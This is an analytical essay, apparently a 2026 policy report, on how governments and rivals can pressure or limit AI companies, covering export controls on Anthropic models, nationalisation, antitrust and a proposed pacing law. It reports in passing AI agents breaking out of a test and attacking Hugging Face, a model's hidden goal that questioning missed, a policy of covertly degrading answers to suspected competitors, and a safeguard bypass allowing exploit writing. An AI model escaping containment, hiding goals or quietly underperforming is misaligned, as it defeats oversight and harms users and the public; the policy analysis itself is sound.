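The Pentagon had power over Anthropic largely because Anthropic had competitors. In the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He could do without Claude because ChatGPT and Grok could do much of the same work. If Claude had been far ahead of both, excluding it would have hurt the military more, and using the Defense Production Act would have been the more tempting choice. A government can therefore punish an AI company more easily when other companies' models can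 replace its own.

A government can also punish a company as a warning to others. Henderson warned that any developer that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. A supplier that shares Anthropic's objections might now keep quiet about them.

### The letter that switched off Fable

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

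The immediate cause of the export controls was a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes reports that an American company had warned officials that people could use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to the Miami Herald, Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would do so. Anthropic called the weakness minor and common to other models. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company's careless response to the problem led to the controls.

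Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about products that might reach foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the department had never before used one against all foreigners.

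The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick treated access to a model over the internet as an export, but Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests that some legislators thought it did not already have it. According to S&P Global (2026), the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

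Even so, a customer with employees in Canada went to court, while Anthropic negotiated. Suing would have been risky. The 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a government agency. A person who deliberately breaks the export rules can also go to prison for up to 20 years, so Anthropic's executives could hardly leave Fable running while they waited for a judge to rule.

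On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days. DW reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

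The interruption probably cost Anthropic a modest amount. The company took in about $127 million a day that quarter. If Fable and Mythos accounted for a tenth of that revenue, it lost at most about $240 million, and some customers presumably used its older models instead.

The government had the upper hand. One letter made a leading model unavailable worldwide, and Anthropic had no comparable way to pressure Washington. But the government had reasons to settle quickly, since American businesses had lost Fable and parts of the NSA had lost Mythos 5. The reported conditions were mild and close to what Anthropic says it wants to do anyway. The episode is therefore strong evidence that the government can stop a company from releasing a model, but much weaker evidence that it can make a company accept something the company strongly opposes.

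Other developers seem to have noticed. On the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos, another company announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them only to a few trusted partners at first, though no law required it to do so.

A business can also use this power against a competitor. In *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Ross Douthat identifies Amazon as the company that found the flaw in Fable. Amazon, which also builds its own models, may simply have reported a real danger. A less honest rival could report a flaw for commercial reasons, and officials who act within hours have little time to find out whether a report is honest.

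### Why other countries have less control

Douthat argues that the Fable order was a warning to every other country. He writes that if whole economies come to run on models that American companies make and Washington regulates, the US government "will control the on-off switch".

Most governments can stop an American model from operating on their territory, but they can't make anyone supply it. If the American government withdrew a model that German hospitals used, Germany could not send police to Anthropic's offices or sue Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, with much hope of success, because Anthropic has to obey the American government. Anthropic may therefore have more power than the German government over the supply of its models, while being much weaker than the American government in nearly every respect.

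Douthat mentions *Europe 2031*, a scenario by European researchers and investors in which the European Union has no strong models of its own and ends up subordinate to the United States or China. He thinks it could be too alarmist, because ordinary trade may continue, Europe has other technologies the world needs, and open models may stay competitive.

Open models are probably the best protection, because no government can recall one that a foreign hospital has already downloaded. If the best open models are about six months behind the leading closed ones, a country that had one ready would lose about six months of progress when Washington cut off access. That would be a nuisance for an office, but it might be dangerous for an agency defending computer networks. The protection would weaken if AI research sped up. A country also needs enough computing power at home to run the model, which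 usually means American chips.

Europe's other technologies give it leverage that works more slowly. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting these machines, new chip factories would suffer over the following years, but Claude would keep running as usual at first. Washington could cut off Europeans' access to Claude long before the export ban hurt chip production.

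The European Union has more formal power over AI developers than most governments do. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

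Such fines are less of a threat to a fast-growing company because the maximum depends on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic could be fined at most about $138 million in 2026, based on its 2025 revenue, which is about 18 hours of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The limit would rise to around $1.5 billion in 2027 if fourth-quarter sales in 2026 match those in the third.

Losing the European market would hurt far more. If a fifth of Anthropic's customers were there, a ban would cost it almost $14 billion a year. Europeans would lose Claude, but they could turn to OpenAI, Google or an open model, so a threat to ban a single company is fairly believable, though a threat to ban all the leading American models would be much less so. Washington might also retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies.

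The act also has important gaps. It doesn't cover military uses, and it exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. A developer that kept its best system inside the company might therefore avoid much of the act, even if that system posed the greatest danger to Europeans.

### From customer to owner

A government that wants lasting control has several options between buying a company's products and buying the company.

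A government can start with its own contracts. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause binds only companies that want to sell to the Pentagon, but if all the leading developers do, it works almost like a law. Licences go further, because they can apply to products that the government doesn't buy. Voluntary promises and new legislation can extend government supervision to developers' internal work.

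The Defense Production Act gives the government an even stronger power by letting the president require companies to accept government orders and put them ahead of others. Anthropic's two limits existed only in its terms of use, so an order might in theory have removed them without changing Claude. Nobody has tested whether the act would allow that. To have a model trained to do something its developers objected to, the government would also need their cooperation.

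A government can also own part of a company. In 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president veto decisions such as moving its headquarters. A golden share might suit an AI developer because it would give the government a say over a few critical matters at almost no cost. But the veto could also let a president block a safety rule or demand a favour.

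The United States has temporarily taken over whole industries in wartime. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before. The government paid the owners rent and returned the lines in 1920. President Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but he had no such law, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A president would therefore probably need authorization from Congress to take over Anthropic.

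Permanent ownership would also be very expensive, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes. At its share price on 1 December, Anthropic was worth nearly $2 trillion, about as much as the federal government borrows in a year. OpenAI and Google would still be outside government ownership, and could hire any researchers who did not want to work for the state. If the people who build Claude left, it would soon be outdated.

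Douthat sees one path leading to "nationalisation in all but name" and another to companies taking over the government in practice. The first could happen without anyone deciding on it. A company whose contracts, exports, releases and computing all depended on official approval might keep its private shareholders but have few important decisions left to make.

### Taking over a failed company or a dangerous one

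*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues for public ownership if the companies fail. The security expert Bruce Schneier published the essay, which he wrote with Sanders, on his site in August 2026. Schneier and Sanders think models are basically commodities that lose their value within months, so OpenAI and Anthropic may never make a lasting profit. But the companies have talented researchers and products that many people value. If investors abandoned the companies, the government could rescue what was useful.

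Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The research would go to something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress. Local or regional utilities would run the computing and charge regulated prices, as many do for water and electricity. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers civil-service salaries and give investors no generous payout. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

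In November, investors valued Anthropic at well over $1 trillion, so the condition for this plan is far from being met. It could still be met, because a fall in demand might leave Anthropic unable to pay for the computing it has promised to buy. Even if the shares were free, running the company would be expensive. At the third-quarter rate, computing alone would cost about $40 billion a year, a fifth of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends on all research and development.

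One reader replied on Schneier's site that if the companies failed, someone would buy the pieces without help from taxpayers. That is probably true, but the likely buyers are companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so a private rescue could leave the industry more concentrated. A more serious problem with public ownership is that if the AI companies failed, it would probably be because cheaper models had become good enough. The public would then have less need to own these companies.

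In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalising AI companies because they are dangerous, whether or not they make money. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He also attacks a bill Anthropic drafted that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman unfairly takes this to mean that Anthropic would permit a model to kill up to 50 people, when a threshold for blocking a release in advance doesn't make smaller harms legal.

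His better evidence comes from the companies' own staff. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anyone who accepts an estimate like Hubinger's has a strong reason to think a few executives should not make these decisions.

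A government that took over an AI company would not necessarily take fewer risks. In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted fewer limits on the model than the company did. Public ownership could reduce one danger, since American developers would no longer need to race each other to release the next model. But the race with China would continue, and a military that owned an AI laboratory might push it to move faster.

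Schneier and Sanders would have the government act when a company is weak and cheap, while Ackerman's argument is strongest when a company has something extraordinarily powerful. By then, buying its shares would probably cost trillions of dollars, and the government might already depend on it. If Congress wanted the option of a takeover at that point, it would have to pass the law and find capable managers well in advance.

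### Combining the company's models with the state's force

The main objection to nationalisation is that it could concentrate more power than either a company or a government has alone. One reader of Schneier and Sanders's essay predicted that the current administration would use a public AI agency for "authoritarian control" rather than the public good.

Davidson and colleagues describe the danger of a president obtaining AI systems that obey only the president. Today, the president would have to persuade or force a developer to build them, and the company's executives could refuse, go to court or tell the newspapers. In a government laboratory, the president might be able to replace a director who refused and try again.

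The Anthropic dispute is a modest example of the benefits of keeping AI developers separate from the government. Because a private company objected, the public learned that the Pentagon wanted no special limits on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Anthropic's lawsuit also let Lin examine the government's memos and emails. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, the same argument would probably have taken place in a classified meeting.

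Private ownership is an unreliable protection, however. Anthropic's refusal reflected the views of its unelected leaders, and the Pentagon soon found other suppliers. And if a company and a government want the same thing, keeping them legally separate would achieve little.

Much would depend on how the public body worked. One advantage of Schneier and Sanders's proposal is that a president who controlled the laboratory would still need computing from utilities owned by cities and regions. Independent directors with fixed terms, outside inspectors and protection for staff who refuse illegal orders would also help, if the courts enforced these rules.

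The United States faced a similar choice with atomic energy. In 1946 Congress made it a government monopoly and put a civilian commission in charge, supervised by a special committee of Congress. This kept nuclear weapons out of private hands and stopped the army from controlling them alone. But strict secrecy made public debate difficult, and the president still has sole authority to order a nuclear attack.

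## Proposals for limiting the power of AI companies

Governments could also limit an AI company's power without owning the company. Each proposal below would weaken one possible source of that power, and each depends on outsiders checking that the company complies.

| Proposal | What it would interrupt | Who would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must sell any model they use themselves | A hidden capability lead | Inspectors who can see which models run on the company's chips |
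| Companies must train models to obey the law | Secret loyalties that could help a coup | Auditors with access to the model's parameters and training data |
| Customers may take their data and their AI worker's memory to a competitor | Lock-in | A competition or consumer regulator |
| Antitrust cases | Harmful mergers, exclusive contracts and bundling | Competition agencies and courts |
| Public money for open-weight models | High prices and dependence on one supplier | Anyone who downloads the model |
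| Public shares or profit sharing | Concentration of income | Auditors and tax authorities |
| A compulsory wait before a new model helps build the next | The research feedback loop | Evaluators working inside the company |

### Selling every model a company uses

Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. If Anthropic built a model that doubled the speed of its research, OpenAI and Google could buy access to the same model, so Anthropic's lead would grow more slowly or not at all. Governments could also see how capable the best models were.

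The rule conflicts with keeping dangerous models away from criminals. Under it, Anthropic could not have limited Mythos to selected defenders in April 2026. Hackers could have bought the model the same day as Apple and Microsoft, before anyone had fixed the flaws it found. In August, Kahn reported that OpenAI had rated an unreleased model called Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. A law forcing OpenAI to sell such a model to everyone would be reckless.

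But a company could also obey the rule by not using the model. If a model was too dangerous to sell, the company could not use it for research either, so it would gain no private advantage from it. However, developers have to run a model to find out how dangerous it is, so the law would need an exception for safety testing. An inspector would then have to judge whether 10,000 copies of a model were being tested or were doing the company's work.

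A safer version would limit the required sales to approved buyers, including competitors, public agencies and outside researchers. That would spread the research advantage without giving criminals a hacking tool. Someone would still have to approve the buyers, and a public agency could abuse that power as easily as a company could.

A company could also comply in name only. It could charge $1 million for a task that costs it $100, or sell access to a thousand copies while running a million itself. The rule would therefore need to limit prices and the share of computing a company reserves for its own use.

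### Models that obey the law

Cotra also proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for the chief executive, or anyone else, to train a model differently in secret. For example, a change to a model's training might need approval from people in several departments and leave a permanent record. The unauthorised change to Grok in 2025, apparently the work of one person, is a small example of what such controls should prevent.

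Auditors would need deep access to the model, because questioning alone failed to reveal the hidden goal in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. They would also have to confirm that the model a company installs in a ministry is the one they examined, which they could do by comparing the two files' digital fingerprints.

Even a model that always obeyed the law would protect people much better from a rogue executive than from a government that changes the law or interprets it aggressively. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and a model trained only to obey the law would have had no basis for refusing any of them. A court may also take months to decide whether an order is legal, while an AI system could carry it out in seconds. Developers could train models to refuse orders when their legality is seriously in doubt, but armies would be reluctant to buy a system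 that might not act until a court had ruled.

### Portability rules and antitrust cases

Portability rules let customers take their data to a new supplier, which reduces lock-in. The European Union's Data Act has given customers of cloud and online software services the right to switch providers since September 2025, and it bans switching fees from January 2027.

There is some evidence that this kind of rule lowers prices. In 1993 American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they switched telephone companies. The economist Brian Viard found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) that AT&T and MCI then cut their prices for toll-free services.

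What an AI worker has learned about an insurance company is harder to transfer to a new supplier than a telephone number. An effective rule on switching suppliers would cover the AI worker's memory, its past decisions and the tests the insurer used to check it. A regulator could give these to a competitor's AI and count how many more mistakes it made than the original. If the transferred records were useless, the insurer would have a legal right to switch but would in practice remain locked in.

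Interoperability rules would require products from different companies to work together. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, and its competitors adopted it. A business can therefore connect its records once and use them with several models. But such rules would do little to limit the power of a company with a large capability lead, because customers who are free to leave will stay if nobody else sells anything as good.

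Antitrust agencies can block a merger, ban an exclusive contract or ask a court to break up a company, but they are slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025. ChatGPT was released while the case was under way. American law also allows a company to gain a monopoly by having a better product, so a lead gained through faster research would probably be legal.

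Splitting a frontier developer in two would create another competitor, but each half would have to pay the fixed cost of staying at the frontier. The case for separating the layers of the industry is stronger. Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor, and a court could limit Amazon's use of one role to gain an advantage in another.

### An open alternative to the leading companies

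In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons. Universities, companies, charities and governments would pool money and computing power so that scientists could work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. Konwinski compares this to the open protocols of the internet, which let people build new products without a telecom company's permission.

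If the commons published strong open-weight models, it would limit what closed developers could charge and protect users from losing access. Outsiders could also examine the models directly, so this proposal needs less official verification than the others.

The obvious obstacle to the commons is money. Konwinski estimates that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, and he accepts that the commons would have less to spend than the largest companies. A rough estimate is that a leading developer spends $20 billion a year on research and training, ten times what a commons with $2 billion would have. Konwinski hopes that limited resources would lead the commons' researchers to better methods. They might, but if they published those methods, the leading companies could use them on far more chips.

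A commons that stayed a year behind could therefore hold down the price of ordinary AI without preventing a runaway lead. Its models could also be misused. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and strip of most safeguards. A government can't recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous.

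### Giving the public a share of the profits

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits they later make. A company might agree to this early, when such profits seem unlikely and the promise costs little. The amount it owed would depend on its profits as a share of world output.

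For example, suppose a company owed nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. In the earlier low case, the company would pay $2.4 billion on a profit of $360 billion. In the high case, it would pay about $750 billion on a profit of $4.9 trillion, or roughly $90 for each person on Earth.

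In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit instead received shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This suggests that companies will renegotiate promises to share profits as very large profits become more likely. A tax or an enforceable contract would be harder to escape.

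A company can also avoid reporting a profit by spending its income on chips and research. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so a windfall clause would have collected nothing from it. Shares partly avoid this problem because their price reflects expected future profits. The closest current equivalents are Anthropic's pledge of 5% of its shares and Altman's suggestion of a 5% public stake in OpenAI. These too would give the public little control.

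### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Amodei first asked AI companies to slow down and has since asked Congress to require it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI is getting better at building better AI and because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it making models safe.

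On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside groups would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with about as much access as employees. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

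The plan would also directly limit the research feedback loop. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to help improve future models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

A 60-day wait would shrink a leading company's capability lead, which the earlier formula gives as 2^(L/D). Suppose capability would otherwise double every month and each doubling needs help from the newest model. The wait would stretch each doubling to about three months, so a company three months ahead would be twice as capable as its rival instead of eight times as capable. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

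*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delays with the AI Futures Project's model. The last two columns use the milestones from the group's forecast.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
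| Wait of 14 days for every improved model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, but Lifland's model suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. All these estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the proposed minimum wait would provide a few months of the year or two that Amodei wanted in September, and the agency would have to provide the rest.

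A company could weaken the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" better than the last. To catch this, evaluators inside the company would have to check which model its researchers were using, as well as read its reports. Lifland's estimates assume, in the rule's favor, that the wait applies to every improvement. Lifland would prefer a limit on how much computing power companies may use for AI research, which wouldn't require deciding whether a model is significantly better.

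Officials could also misuse the power to block models. After the Fable order in June, it is easy to imagine them using it to punish a company or extract favours. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland expects that disputes over these decisions will be unavoidable, but would still rather give the power to the government than trust each company to judge its own risks. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

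### Whether safety rules would protect the largest companies

David Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. He argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can spread over far more sales than a start-up can. In August he had called the idea of an AI regulator a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would queue similarly while China moved ahead.

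He is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies. If compliance cost $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.15% of its revenue on it at the third-quarter rate, while a start-up with $200 million in revenue would spend half. But the rule would barely change how many companies can afford to develop frontier models. In the earlier entry model, with customers spending $160 billion and each developer paying a fixed cost of $20 billion, adding $100 million to that cost lowers the number of viable companies from 2.83 to 2.82. Whether the rules protect large companies therefore depends mainly on which small companies have to follow them.

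Amodei replies, as he did in August, that the rules Anthropic supports spare smaller competitors. Kahn reports that these rules include revenue thresholds like the one in SB 53, and that some exempt companies that spend little on training or apply only to the most capable models.

*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports Sacks's objection to the threshold in a bill drafted by Anthropic, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is about three times what DeepSeek used for V3, whose final training run cost just over $5 million. A start-up could afford that much computing now, and more will be able to each year as prices fall. Sacks seems to be right about this, but Congress could fix the problem by adding a revenue threshold, as California did, or by regularly raising the computing threshold.

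He also worries about the effect on businesses that adapt small models for their own use. A badly written law could require a bank that retrains an open model to undergo the same audits as the company that built the model. Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier developers, so whether this happens also depends on how the law is written.

Other parts of the plan don't fit the accusation well. A company that wanted protection from regulation and lawsuits would normally ask Congress to override state laws and limit its liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing both. Under the plan, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and victims could still sue a company that had followed every federal rule.

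There are still reasons for suspicion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. If everyone slowed equally, it would stay in front for longer. Christian Catalini's argument about scarce complements also suggests a motive, since a developer that is losing its lead needs something competitors can't copy, such as a licence that is hard to obtain. Sacks has interests of his own, because he co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups.

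Konwinski shares the concern about concentration but takes the dangers of AI seriously. He objects to a few companies deciding, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy under which a model could give worse answers, without notice, to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

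### Competition and time for safety

Competition limits what any one company can do with its power, but it also gives each company less time to make its systems safe. A developer that is six months ahead can spend six months on extra testing before it loses its lead, compared with two weeks for a developer that is two weeks ahead.

| Arrangement | Time available before a rival catches up | Main checks on abuse |
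|---|---|---|
| Several American companies two weeks apart | Two weeks | Customers and governments can switch supplier |
| One company six months ahead | Six months | Its own government |
| A joint American project | Four to six months, if Chinese developers are that far behind | Whatever laws govern the project |
| Several companies under the same compulsory wait | At least the length of the wait | Competing companies and the regulator |

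Having more companies also creates more chances for a serious accident. If four developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is almost 8%. A single developer with more time might reduce its risk to 1%, but if its leaders wanted to misuse the system, nobody else would have a comparable one to stop them.

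However, a company with a six-month lead could use the time to extend its lead instead of being more careful. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays near the front so that others copy its safety practices. He argues that other companies may copy the practices but also speed up to compete with Anthropic.

Cotra's two remedies are meant to make a leading company less dangerous even if it has no equal competitors. A compulsory wait would instead give every company more time and leave several of them in the market.

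Antitrust law limits voluntary agreements among AI companies. Any company can slow down by itself, but if several agree to slow down together, customers may get worse products than competition would have produced. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei thought coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Both statements became evidence in a lawsuit within a week.

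Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down AI. Their case relies mainly on the executives' public replies to Amodei's essay of 12 September (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Publicly agreeing with an idea is very different from making a binding deal to delay products, but the suit may make executives more cautious about discussing such a deal.

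AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another structure for safety talks.

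Much safety work may not need an antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies several ways to cooperate. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One suggestion was for the Justice Department to review specific agreements in advance and state whether it would challenge them.

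AI companies could probably share test methods or warn each other about attacks and still pass antitrust review. An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier. One expert cites a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Judges might be equally unwilling to accept safety as a reason for AI companies to compete less.

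Legislation avoids most of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors, but it would not bind developers in China. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he favours pausing AI research and negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead. He supports export controls on chips and coordination with China on safety. The controls would give American companies more time, but could also make China less willing to agree to limits of its own.
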